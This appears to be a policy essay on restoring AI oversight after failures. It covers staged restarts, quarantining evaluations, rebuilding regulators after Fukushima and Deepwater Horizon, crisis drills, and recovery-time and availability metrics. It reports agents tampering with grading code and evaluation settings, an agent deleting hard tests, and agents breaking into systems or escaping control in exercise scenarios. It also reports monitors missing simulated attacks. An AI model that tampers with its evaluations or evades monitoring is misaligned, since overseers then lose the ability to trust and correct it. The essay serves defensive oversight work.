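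If keeping the system stopped costs $200,000 a day and a repeat of the incident would cost $20 million, another day of investigation is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of a repeat by at least one percentage point. The first few days will often do that. After a month, investigators may be learning so little that a limited restart makes more sense, especially as they will also learn from the restart.

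A staged return can reduce the harm from a suspension by restoring the most valuable uses first. The government did this on 26 June, when it let approved defenders use Mythos 5 before the public regained Fable 5. But Anthropic described the approved group as a set of US organisations, so defenders abroad had to keep waiting. Publishing the criteria for early access would help others qualify and make it harder for officials to favour their friends.

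Certifiers also need deadlines. If a certifier misses one, the decision should pass to a named deputy or a court. The system shouldn't restart automatically, because then a certifier who is ill or overworked would in effect approve the restart. The conditions for restarting should match the severity of the failure. A coding assistant that stopped because of a false alarm needs a quick check of the alarm, while an agent that broke into another company needs something closer to the Davis-Besse process.

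A careful restart is much less disruptive when users have a substitute. Davis-Besse could stay shut for two years partly because other power stations supplied its customers. In June, Anthropic's other models stayed available, so most people could keep working. The defenders who relied on Mythos 5 for its special abilities had no equal substitute, so an overseer should identify such users before a stop and help them prepare.

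Quick restarts after false alarms also make people more willing to stop a system. An engineer on night duty will press the stop button sooner if they expect a needless stop to last two hours rather than nineteen days.

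## Rebuilding the overseer and returning to normal rules

A staged restart depends on certifiers who can judge the evidence. If the body that should certify the restart has itself failed, its approval proves little, and the repaired AI system would return to service under the same people, tools and habits that missed the first fault. A fallback authority can temporarily take over certification, but someone still has to rebuild the normal overseer and return its powers.

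### What reconstitution involves

Continuity planners call this task reconstitution. A US government template, *Reconstitution Plan/Annex Template and Instructions* (2018), defines it as the process by which surviving or replacement staff resume normal operations at the original site or a new one. In FEMA's version, an agency appoints a reconstitution manager and writes a plan before any disaster. After a disaster, the manager's team reports on the state of the staff, buildings and records, and proposes courses of action to the leaders. It then hires and trains replacements, repairs damaged records and resumes work in order of priority.

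FEMA designed its method mainly for an agency that has lost its offices or staff. A flooded agency can use its old procedures in a new building, but an AI overseer that approved a dangerous system needs better procedures. It also needs trustworthy tools, and it has to regain legitimacy, because companies will resist orders from a body that they and the courts no longer trust.

FEMA requires the reconstitution team to be separate from the staff who keep essential functions running. Another FEMA document stresses that the two groups must coordinate their plans. At an AI overseer, their plans could easily conflict. The emergency staff might want to keep using a suspect log-sorting tool because it is fast, while the reconstitution team wants to preserve it untouched as evidence. Copying the tool before anyone uses it again would satisfy both groups.

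### Quarantining suspect evaluations

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI retrieved private grading code and changed evaluation settings. Carlucci and colleagues think the risk of losing control is especially acute when AI systems can write to a developer's own code and infrastructure, and perhaps to the pipelines that train and evaluate them. A system can corrupt an evaluation without being hostile. For example, a coding agent told to speed up a set of tests might delete the slowest ones, which may also be the hardest.

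The recovery team should first find the last date on which someone independently confirmed that the evaluations worked. It should then list everything the system could have changed since then, including test questions, scores, grading code and written summaries. Access records are a better guide than signs of tampering, because a skilful change may leave no signs. The team should save a copy of each item as evidence, label the item unconfirmed and stop staff from basing decisions on it.

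The quarantine also has to cover whatever people made using the suspect results, including decisions. Suppose a system could alter evaluation scores from March onwards. In May, engineers used those scores to train a monitor, which staff used in June to decide which agents needed human review. The monitor and the June decisions belong in quarantine even if the system never had access to either.

To rebuild the evaluation, the team can restore the grading code from a copy the system could never reach. The team should write new test questions, since the system may have seen the old ones, and run them on separate machines. People should grade a sample by hand and check it against outside records, such as a bank's log of payments.

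If the model now scores lower, the cause may be tampering or harder questions. The team can check by giving both sets of questions to an older model that had no access to the evaluation. If the older model's score falls by about the same amount, the new questions are probably harder. If only the suspect model's score falls, the old result should stay in quarantine.

### Re-examining earlier approvals

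Fixing the evaluation doesn't cancel the approvals that relied on it. An overseer therefore has to review the decisions it made while its judgement was impaired, starting with those still in force that could lead to irreversible harm.

Suppose the imaginary national oversight body granted 400 approvals in that period, and a full review of each takes two staff-days. Ten reviewers would need 80 working days, or about four months, to review them all. They could instead review the 40 most dangerous approvals in eight days, then a random sample of 60 from the other 360 in 12 days. If they found no mistakes in the sample, they could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 5 per cent of the 360 were wrong. That could still mean 18 bad approvals, so they should still review the remaining 300, but could do so more slowly. One serious mistake should lead to a full review of every approval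 of the same kind.

The body could suspend the few approvals that look dangerous and put temporary limits on the others until reviewers reach them. Cancelling all 400 at once would be simpler, but it would punish operators who had done nothing wrong and could interrupt services that patients or customers need.

Reviewing decisions one at a time can also miss a gradual loosening of the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found that AI developers' published frameworks describe controls such as access limits and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules they enforce. Code reviewers who check individual changes may not notice what many small ones add up to. Companies may have someone who tracks the combined effect without disclosing it. An overseer can check for gradual loosening by comparing an agent's complete set of permissions at the start and end of the impaired period.

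### Finding the cause from outside

The failed oversight body holds many of the records an investigator needs, but it has reasons to blame the AI company or a single employee. Its staff may also have the same blind spot that caused the failure. An outsider should therefore establish the cause, and should have access to the overseers' messages and the power to question them. The METR investigation of July's events examined the agents but not OpenAI's own decisions.

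The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing the largest marine oil spill in US history. On 22 May, President Obama announced an independent commission, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, to find the causes and recommend reforms. It reported after six months of work, although Congress never gave it the power to compel witnesses. According to KUNC (2011), the commission's leaders said that the regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules.

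Investigators should ask separately what caused the accident and why the overseer didn't prevent it. For example, a drilling company can be fully to blame for an explosion that a competent inspector would have prevented.

### Repairing, splitting or replacing the body

The inquiry's findings should determine how far the reform goes.

| Remedy | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The body has a sound mandate but lacks skills, tools or money | Old habits return once attention fades |
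| Split | The same managers have duties that conflict | The new bodies duplicate work or leave gaps |
| Replace | The industry has captured the body, or nobody trusts its decisions | Experienced staff leave, or the same staff carry on under a new name |

A ministry that both promotes the AI industry and approves its models might need to be split. Splitting would not help an independent safety institute that missed a dangerous model because it had too few engineers. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after a nuclear disaster, and the United States split its offshore drilling regulator.

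### Japan's new nuclear regulator

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which interviewed 1,167 people. In its July 2012 report, the commission called the accident man-made and found that the regulators and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami could cut off all power at the site. It also warned that changing the names of institutions would not solve the problem.

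In June, parliament had passed a law to replace the agency, and the new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened on 19 September 2012. Five commissioners run it, and the prime minister appoints them with parliament's consent. The authority is attached to the environment ministry rather than the ministry that promotes nuclear power. The law also restricted staff from moving back to ministries that promote nuclear energy, with exceptions in the first five years. These rules mattered because most of the first staff came from the bodies that the authority replaced.

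The authority's new safety standards took effect on 8 July 2013 and applied to existing reactors as well as new ones. Operators could no longer rely on old approvals and had to show that each reactor met the new standards. Sendai 1 was the first to restart under them, on 11 August 2015.

In July 2012, before the new authority existed, Japan's government made one exception and let two reactors at Ohi restart under interim criteria because it feared power shortages. They ran until September 2013 and restarted in 2018 after passing the new review. A government in a similar position could let an essential AI system run under temporary limits while it rebuilds the overseer, but it should require a full review later.

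An International Atomic Energy Agency team that visited in January 2016 credited the authority with independence and transparency but recommended better inspections and stronger technical skills. Japan changed its inspection law in 2017, and the new inspection system began in April 2020, more than seven years after the authority opened.

In November 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the reactor. This was its first refusal under the new standards. But the new regulator still relied on the operator for much of its evidence, and the operator had earlier delayed the review by rewriting geological data in its application.

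### The US offshore drilling regulator

From 1982, the Minerals Management Service, part of the US Department of the Interior, leased offshore sites to oil companies, collected the revenue and regulated safety. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* quotes the national commission's finding that the agency had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The agency's funding also stayed flat for two decades while deepwater drilling grew rapidly, according to ARCUS, an Arctic research consortium.

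The department ordered the split on 19 May 2010, three days before Obama announced the inquiry into the causes. It first moved revenue collection to a separate office. On 1 October 2011 it divided the rest into the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, which handled leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. The department had lifted its moratorium on deepwater drilling in October 2010, so companies could apply to drill again a year before the new safety bureau existed.

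The commission's leaders thought the early changes didn't go far enough because every division still reported to the same undersecretary, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*. The commission wanted an independent safety agency inside the department and wanted fees from oil leases to pay for the regulation.

The new safety bureau took years to change how it worked. Almost six years after the explosion, the Government Accountability Office reported in *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) that investigators still used procedures from before the disaster, which had no requirements for planning an investigation or gathering evidence. The bureau also had no criteria for when to warn a company and when to fine it. It had hired a consultant in 2012 to assess its oversight, and again in 2013 to develop enforcement tools, but did not act on the assessment or use the tools.

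The bureau had even reversed one of its reforms. In 2011 it made regional environmental staff report to headquarters, so that regional managers who favoured drilling couldn't overrule them. In February 2015 it put the staff back under the regional managers, without giving a reason in its planning documents.

The reformers also neglected staff who knew the work. Oil & Gas Journal reports that in 2012 the bureau began developing a way to target inspections at the riskiest platforms, but halted the trial in 2016 after finding problems with the risk model and the inspection instructions. Officials told GAO that headquarters had not made good use of what experienced regional staff knew. Staff of a failed body often know which new procedures will work, even though they may be the wrong people to judge its failure.

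Outside pressure eventually helped. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring to its list of high-risk government programmes. According to GAO, the bureau issued the missing procedures in 2017 and 2018, six to seven years after the split, and approved five new environmental compliance posts in 2020. GAO later judged that the restructuring had met all its criteria, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle*. But GAO's 2024 review, *Offshore Oil and Gas*, found that the bureau did not effectively enforce deadlines for dealing with old wells and platforms, and rarely fined companies.

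On 10 July 2026 the government put the two bureaus back together but left revenue collection separate. In the order that created the combined agency, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, the Department of the Interior argues that the separation duplicated managers and computer systems. It adds that the post-2010 safety rules remain in force and that reviews blamed the disaster mainly on companies.

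The duplication may be real, but the point about blame does not settle whether one agency should both lease sites and enforce safety, because the old regulator could have been outmatched even if it did not cause the explosion. The order also links the merger to the administration's "energy dominance" priorities and gives the new director up to nine months to set clear lines of authority for safety enforcement. In *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger*, Stevenson (2026) reports that people who had investigated the old regulator warned of trouble for safety and environmental oversight.

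Two days before the order, senior Democrats had asked GAO to investigate the merger (Rep. Jared Huffman's office, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). GAO's findings could show whether enforcement suffers. In August the agency's acting head, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, 2026), the company that had cemented the well that blew out in 2010. The move makes the agency's independence harder to believe, though it doesn't prove that the industry influenced the merger.

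The Secretary of the Interior ordered both the split and the merger, so neither needed a vote in Congress. Japan, by contrast, wrote its regulator's independence into law. A government that separates AI safety from AI promotion should do the same, because a minister can undo an administrative reform once public attention has moved on.

### Handing emergency powers back

A rebuilt overseer should get its powers back when someone outside it has confirmed that it can do the work. FEMA requires agencies to plan how control will return from the emergency team, and to establish that they can perform all their essential functions at the restored site. An AI overseer has to meet a harder test, because a fully staffed office can still miss the same problems it missed before.

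The fallback team and the rebuilt body could work side by side for a few weeks. Suppose both judge the same 50 cases, and an outside tester has planted faults in ten of them. If the rebuilt body misses four planted faults and the fallback team misses one, the handover should wait while the rebuilt body finds out why it missed more.

The overseer can then regain its powers in stages. It could start with the power to receive reports and suspend systems. The power to approve restarts should come last, because mistakes there tend to do more harm. Until then, the fallback authority would keep that power, and both bodies need a written record of which powers each one holds.

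Emergency orders may expire on a set date, but their effects can last. The fallback authority may have cancelled licences, hired contractors or copied confidential data. The restored body should confirm, change or reverse each decision, and publish its reasons where it safely can. It should also revoke the fallback authority's passwords and signing keys, or that authority will keep unsupervised power.

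If the normal rules let the failure happen, the government should amend them through ordinary legislation, with public debate, instead of leaving emergency rules in place because they seem to work.

### Speed and the freedom to change course

Gruetzemacher argues that people should judge a recovery by more than how fast it restores what existed before. A recovery that gets infrastructure running but closes off future choices or concentrates power would be inadequate, because people may need to respond differently next time. The argument draws on Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), who say in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that humans must keep meaningful agency as they come to live alongside AI, and that this requires enough stability among competing powers.

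Suppose a government loses its ability to monitor advanced AI. It could restore monitoring in a week by buying the largest developer's tool and giving one minister permanent power to stop any model. Building independent tools and dividing the power between an agency and a court might take three months. The first plan is faster, but the government would depend on a company it is supposed to oversee, and a later minister could use the power against that company's rivals.

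But going three months without monitoring could be worse, since an undetected failure might close off far more choices than a bad contract would. "Keeping options open" can also become an excuse for never deciding, and Gruetzemacher offers no way to measure it. The government could use the developer's tool temporarily, with an end date, a right to export its data and a second team checking a sample of the results. That would give it some monitoring within a week and still let it build its own tools.

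The American merger raises another difficulty, because an arrangement that is easy to change is also easy to weaken. A government should make tools and suppliers easy to replace, since AI changes quickly, but make it hard to remove limits on power, such as court review or the separation of safety from promotion.

### When a crisis uses up the staff needed for reform

Critics can object that an overseer must do all this work when it is least able to. Its best investigators are still handling the emergency, and it has spent its money on contractors. By the time the investigators are free, politicians may have moved on to another problem.

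Sahoo (2026) makes a strong version of this objection in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*. In Sahoo's account, each crisis uses up emergency funds and expert analysts. Managers keep interrupting the people who work on long-term risks, so those people leave, and eventually the institution can no longer plan ahead. Rebuilding then has to compete for money with the next crisis and with AI systems that seem more efficient than people. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with standard safeguards.

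These numbers come from a theoretical model of a future with AI far more capable than today's, so they can't support a forecast. The mechanism is plausible for a small agency, but crises can also create support for reform. The US government ordered the break-up of its offshore regulator 29 days after the explosion, and Japan's parliament replaced the country's nuclear regulator within 18 months. The US government produced a new organisation chart quickly but took most of a decade to produce the investigation procedures. Attention after a disaster seems more useful for passing laws than for the slow work of writing procedures and training staff.

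Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected prevention budgets that crisis managers can't spend. Few countries will amend their constitutions for this, but a legislature could give an AI oversight body a separate recovery fund and require legislative approval before anyone uses the money for something else. This protection would be weaker because the legislature could remove it.

To protect people's time, a standing plan should also name a reconstitution team that has no duties in the emergency response. In the earlier example, reviewing the 40 most dangerous approvals and the sample of 60 took 200 staff-days. A team of four could finish that review in 50 working days without taking anyone away from the response. In quiet years, the team could re-examine old approvals, which would keep its skills fresh and might uncover unnoticed failures.

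Much of the remaining work can happen before the crisis. The body can store clean copies of its evaluation tools and sign contracts with outside investigators who have already passed security checks. Officials can also draft the law that would split or replace the body, and settle the details after an inquiry has found the cause of the failure.

The plan should also make it hard to abandon reforms quietly. GAO reported in 2012 that the Department of the Interior did not consistently track outside reviewers' recommendations or make sure it resolved them promptly. An AI overseer could publish each recommendation with a responsible official and a deadline, and report missed deadlines to the legislature. An outside auditor should decide when a recommendation is complete, and check again a few years later in case managers have reversed it.

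## Testing the arrangements and measuring recovery time

A reconstitution team, a list of successors and a store of clean evaluation tools may all exist and still fail when someone needs them. An oversight body can find many faults beforehand by testing its plan. The easiest test is to read the plan critically, and the most realistic is to work without the AI for a while. Discussion exercises and unannounced call-outs fall in between.

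### Four ways to test a plan

In a document review, someone who didn't write the plan checks it against other records. If the plan lets a deputy director issue stop orders, the reviewer looks for the signed delegation and asks who holds the post today. The review takes a few days and finds gaps in the plan, but it can't show whether the deputy would answer the phone at 3 a.m. or make a good decision. Governments can review their own capabilities similarly. Mengesha and colleagues report that Britain's 2026 National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and that a red team challenged the assessment for the first time.

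In a discussion exercise, often called a tabletop, a facilitator reveals an invented crisis in stages and the players say what they would do. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, describes a role-play about a failing AI system that takes only 60 minutes. Tabletops are good at exposing disagreements, such as when two officials each believe the other has the power to order a stop. But a player can say "I'd have the cloud company cut it off" without knowing whom to call or whether the company would obey, and the game continues as if the call had worked.

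An oversight body could test whether its successors are able to take over by alerting them all, unannounced, at 2 a.m. on a Sunday. It would then measure how long one of them takes to log in, sign a dummy order with a hardware key and get the cloud company's equipment to accept it. This tests the phone numbers, passwords, keys and the company's readiness together. It doesn't test judgement, because nobody has to weigh evidence. The order also needs a label so that the company doesn't cut off a real customer, which means the company's staff will know it is a drill.

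In the most demanding test, staff do their real work with the AI tools switched off, as in the 72-hour proposal for chemical plants. Only this test shows how fast the backlog grows, how many more mistakes people make as they tire, and which forgotten programs depend on the AI. It can also harm people who depend on the service, so the body should start with one team in a quiet week and be ready to switch the tools back on. The test is easier than a real failure because the tools can be restored if needed.

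Switching the AI off also rehearses only its absence. Scopelliti, in *What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Crisis?*, argues that organisations should rehearse a harder case, in which an AI agent that manages emergencies is running, has permission to act and is wrong. Staff would have to do five things:

- notice that the agent is behaving abnormally
- cut it off from its systems, passwords and tools
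- return its permissions to accountable people
- continue the emergency response without it
- work out what it did before they regained control

A tester could give staff a copy of the agent with planted errors, on a separate network, and see how many of the five they manage.

### What AI crisis exercises have found

Most of the AI crisis exercises that governments and researchers have described publicly are tabletops. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four two-hour exercises that RAND ran over two months from spring 2025, all using the same scenario. Fifty people played senior members of the US National Security Council. Seventeen were current or former officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is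 responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If an AI agent had attacked, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They saw no way to do both. Some measures made sense in every case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. An overseer could build its default plan from measures like these, for use when the cause of a failure is not yet known.

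Players in all four runs doubted that the United States could shut down connected machines on a wide scale, and they wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care. In one run, players pointed out the agents would probably have compromised the communication networks that officials needed to organise a response. Players also said the government had neither a plan for responding to such an attack nor the means to carry out such a plan.

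European officials struggled with an earlier step. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had funded and publicly backed the model's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. A competitor then released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run with few safeguards, which left the government with no company to pressure.

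The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would make an AI incident a national crisis. They also had no independent way to evaluate the model, so they relied on the developer's account of its risks. Other researchers have found similar gaps by reading laws and plans. RAND helped run both the American and European exercises, so their results are not fully independent of each other.

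France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a larger exercise on 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit. According to its *AI & Cyber* (2025), more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part. In one scenario, attackers used a flaw in an open-source model to steal data through an AI office assistant. In the other, a hostile state corrupted the video surveillance data that an airport's AI control system relied on. The participants recommended that organisations write manual procedures to replace or bypass AI in critical processes, and that their crisis exercises include any AI system they already use. ANSSI has published the scenario and instructions in English, so a small overseer could run the exercise without designing its own.

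RAND has repeated its format many times. Girven, who works on the programme, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds. Another *Infinite Potential* report (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs with 119 participants of a scenario about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus.

Even hundreds of runs leave much untested. RAND designed the game so that players needed no preparation. This suits an unfamiliar crisis, but the runs in Smith and colleagues' report therefore didn't test anyone's existing plan. They also began after someone had noticed the attack. In *Responding to the Unknown*, a simulation by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), players instead started with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The US cybersecurity agency,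 CISA, came closer to testing a real plan. Its *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes exercises, begun in 2024, in which AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for AI security incidents while the agency could still correct it.

AI companies have also begun rehearsing for "the day after" a major attack, according to an October 2026 Axios report. In *The Day After 2*, Lawson (2026) objects that cybersecurity policy has followed the same pattern for thirty years, in which experts imagine a catastrophe and the news media then treat their worry as evidence that it is coming. Lawson is right that an exercise can't show how likely its scenario is. But it can reveal practical problems, such as nobody having the cloud company's emergency number, that are worth knowing about even if the catastrophe never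 happens. The companies' planning reportedly included a push to educate members of Congress, so it is reasonable to ask whether a given exercise was meant to find faults or to persuade an audience.

### How financial firms have to test

Financial regulation offers an established model that goes beyond discussion. Shelby explains that British firms that have set their outage limits must also map the resources each important service depends on and show that they can stay within the limits in severe but plausible scenarios.

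The duty to stay within the limits took full effect in 2025 and covers AI systems as it does other technology. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires resilience testing, incident reporting and oversight of technology suppliers.

The demonstration is the most useful requirement for an AI overseer. The scenario assumes that a bank's supplier has already failed, so the bank can't satisfy the requirement by arguing that the supplier is reliable. The imaginary oversight body could likewise assume that a developer refuses access for a week while one of the three officials who can sign orders is abroad, and then show how it would meet its deadlines.

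Outage limits miss an AI system that stays online while its answers get worse. An overseer should therefore measure recovery time from when the answers start to go wrong, even if it has to work out that moment afterwards.

### Measuring recovery against a deadline

Recovery time has four parts, and a drill should record each one separately, because they call for different repairs.

| Measure | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
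|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Oversight stops working | Someone recognises the failure |
| Time to decide | Someone recognises the failure | A person with authority declares it and activates the fallback |
| Time to hand over | That person activates the fallback | The fallback team can use its powers |
| Time to restore | The fallback team can use its powers | People can again know what the system is doing, judge it and stop it |

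The total matters only in comparison with the time until the harm can't be undone. The overseer also needs time to use its restored abilities, so the condition is:

Detect + decide + hand over + restore + act < time until irreversible harm

In the earlier example, the oversight body had four hours to restore incident reporting if it failed just as a model escaped. Suppose the body disables its reporting line in a drill. Staff take 90 minutes to notice, 30 minutes to decide what to do and 15 minutes to hand over to a backup team, which needs another 2 hours and 45 minutes to start receiving reports. No single step looks slow, but together they take five hours, an hour over the limit.

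When a failure is hard to notice, detection can take up most of the recovery time. Suppose the hospital whose scan-reading tool missed bleeds for 30 days needed one more day to decide what to do and three to restore proper checks. Halving the restoration time would save a day and a half, while halving the detection time would save 15 days. Scopelliti calls the interval between an agent crossing a boundary and people recognising it the "Detection Gap". A drill can't measure this gap if it starts with an announcement that oversight has failed. The tester has to plant a fault without telling staff when, then record how long they take to notice it.

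The body should report its slowest time and the share of drills that met the four-hour limit, because an average can hide a dangerous result. If five drills take 2, 2, 3, 3 and 9 hours, the average of 3.8 hours is within the limit even though one drill missed it. OpenAI has new 30-minute targets, but only timed, unannounced drills would show how often its staff meet them.

### How much of the time oversight works

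Engineers summarise the reliability of equipment that fails and gets repaired as its availability, the share of time it works. The same formula can describe an overseer:

Availability = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + restoration time)

Here the time between failures is the average period of working oversight, and the restoration time covers all four parts of recovery, starting when the failure begins. If oversight works for an average of 180 days between failures and takes 20 days to restore, it is available 180 ÷ 200, or 90 per cent, of the time. Halving the restoration time to 10 days raises availability to 180 ÷ 190, or about 94.7 per cent. Doubling the time between failures to 360 days has the same effect (360 ÷ 380), because availability depends only on the ratio of the two times. Either change would cut the days without oversight from about 37 a year to about 19.

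Availability is easy to get wrong when failures go unnoticed. Suppose each failure now lasts ten days before anyone notices it, and then takes 20 days to fix. True availability falls to 180 ÷ 210, or 86 per cent. A body that starts counting when it notices the failure will record 190 good days and 20 bad ones. It will report availability of 90.5 per cent, higher than before, even though its detection has become worse.

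Even a correct availability figure does not show when the gaps occur, and one short gap at the wrong time can be enough to cause a failure. Oversight that works 99.9 per cent of the time still fails for almost nine hours a year. If those hours are consecutive and begin as a model escapes, the imaginary body will miss its deadline, because it has only four hours to spare. The formula also gives the same result for many short gaps as for one long gap. A body that loses oversight for two hours after every 18 hours of work has the same 90 per cent availability as one that loses it for 20 days after every 180, but only the two-hour gaps fit within the four-hour margin.

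Failures may also coincide with danger more often than chance would suggest. An intruder can disable monitoring before attacking, and an agent that changes evaluation settings, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, creates the gap in oversight itself. Partial failures are also hard to count, because an overseer that can see a system but not stop it is only partly working. Availability is useful for comparing years, but an overseer should also publish its longest gap.

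### How little a few clean drills prove

Drills are so few that even a perfect record is weak evidence. The method that put an upper limit on the payments agent's fault rate works for drills too, but such small numbers need the exact formula. Here *n* is the number of clean drills in a row, and *p* is the highest failure rate they still allow at 95 per cent confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Clean drills in a row | True failure rate could still be as high as |
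|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even if the plan succeeds in ten drills out of ten, it could still fail in about one emergency in four. Ten runs of one scenario with the same experienced team are weaker evidence than the table suggests. At four drills a year, a body would need almost 15 years to complete 59. Weekly call-outs would reach that number in just over a year, but they would show only that people answer and can sign orders.

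Automated parts of a plan are easier to test many times. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested AI monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, in ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial, caught eight in every trial, and caught the other 12 in only some trials. A tester who tried each attack once could therefore have recorded several of those 12 as covered. Even for the eight attacks that were always caught, ten trials are few enough to allow a miss rate of up to 26 per cent for each. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't show what share of real misbehaviour would escape notice.

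Repeating a drill won't reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and, Axios reports, found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Drills should also involve outsiders like this, and an organization whose drills always succeed should have an outsider write a harder scenario for the next one.

### Signs that a plan exists only on paper

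Some faults are so common and so cheap to find that an overseer should look for them before paying for a realistic drill:

- *The plan names people who have left.* A tester can call every number on the list in an afternoon.
- *Nobody has drafted the powers.* The plan says that a deputy "will be authorised" to stop a system, but there is no signed delegation, or no law that would allow one.
- *Nobody has restored the backups.* Staff copy the logs every night but have never rebuilt a searchable record from the copies on a clean machine.
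- *Everyone knows the date of the drill.* People charge their phones, postpone holidays and put the best team on duty. A large difference between announced and unannounced results shows how much this helps.
- *The partners don't know their role.* The cloud company's night staff have never heard of the body whose orders they are supposed to obey.
- *The same fault appears in one drill report after another.* The body is holding drills but not repairing what they find.

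## How much to spend on recovery and how much on prevention

Backup teams, independent tools and unannounced drills cost money that an overseer could spend on preventing failures. Safety researchers have debated this choice since the 1970s, mostly for nuclear power and industrial chemicals. The choice is harder for AI because some failures might leave nobody able to recover.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

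Four days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to a science magazine. Anticipation means preventing harm, while resilience is the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur.

Wildavsky thought society relied too heavily on anticipation. People learn from mistakes, so a rule that forbids any trial without a guarantee against error also stops them learning. Far more harms are possible than ever happen, and an organisation that guards against all of them will have few resources left for the one it didn't foresee. Wildavsky would guard only against the most likely or most dangerous harms and rely on variety to cope with the rest. A country with several sources of energy, for example, can manage if one fails. By the same reasoning, an AI overseer should have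 monitoring tools from more than one supplier.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety* that anticipation works only if people know what the harm will be, how likely it is and which remedy is effective. Resilience instead needs general resources, such as capable organisations, money and good communications, which help with problems nobody predicted.

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, but argued that resilience is usually better. According to Short (1990), who reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky's preference depends on whether people can predict the danger and whether they know what to do about it. The table adds illustrative AI examples.

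| Can people predict the danger? | Do they know what to do? | Wildavsky's preference | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Anticipation | An agent might delete files, and its operator can withhold permission to delete |
| Yes | No | More resilience, less anticipation | People will get around a model's safeguards, but nobody can block every method |
| No | Yes | More resilience, less anticipation | An update causes a strange new fault, but the operator can reinstall the old version |
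| No | No | Resilience | Agents from many companies interact in ways nobody has seen before |

Short objects that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and says little about how they are distributed. When the hospital's scan-reading tool missed bleeds, for instance, the hospital learned from mistakes that harmed patients. Short also credits much of the improvement in public health to governments that looked for hazards early, which is a form of anticipation.

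People must also survive a failure to learn from it. Jones, Holling and Peterman (1975), in *Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes*, were sympathetic to resilience but pointed out that nobody could build a trial nuclear plant and expect its failure to fill the gaps in their knowledge. Learning a system's limit from its collapse is of little value if nobody can restore the system.

Wildavsky's own reasoning supports an exception for some AI failures. He wrote that the more people trust future generations to choose wisely, the more they can leave to resilience. A permanent loss of control over AI would take away future generations' ability to choose, however wise they were.

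### Perrow and the high-reliability reply

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow started from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and argued that adding warnings and safeguards can't make some systems safe, because their complexity makes failures inevitable.

Normal accident theory, summarised in the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, depends on two properties of a system, complexity and tight coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways the designers never imagined. In a tightly coupled system, a failure spreads quickly because there is no slack and no substitute for the part that failed. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can teach a sick lecturer's class. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers can understand how it fails. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island,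 operators could easily have handled any one of four failures alone, but the combination misled them, and they made things worse by following their training.

Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, although they may be very rare. If a system of this kind could cause a catastrophe, Perrow concluded, society should abandon it, scale it back sharply or redesign it with simpler interactions and looser coupling, even though inescapable accidents might seem to be a reason to spend on recovery. Perrow later wrote in The Montreal Review's *Normal Accidents* that perhaps such a system "should not exist". For AI, redesign could mean keeping agents on separate networks and giving each one fewer permissions.

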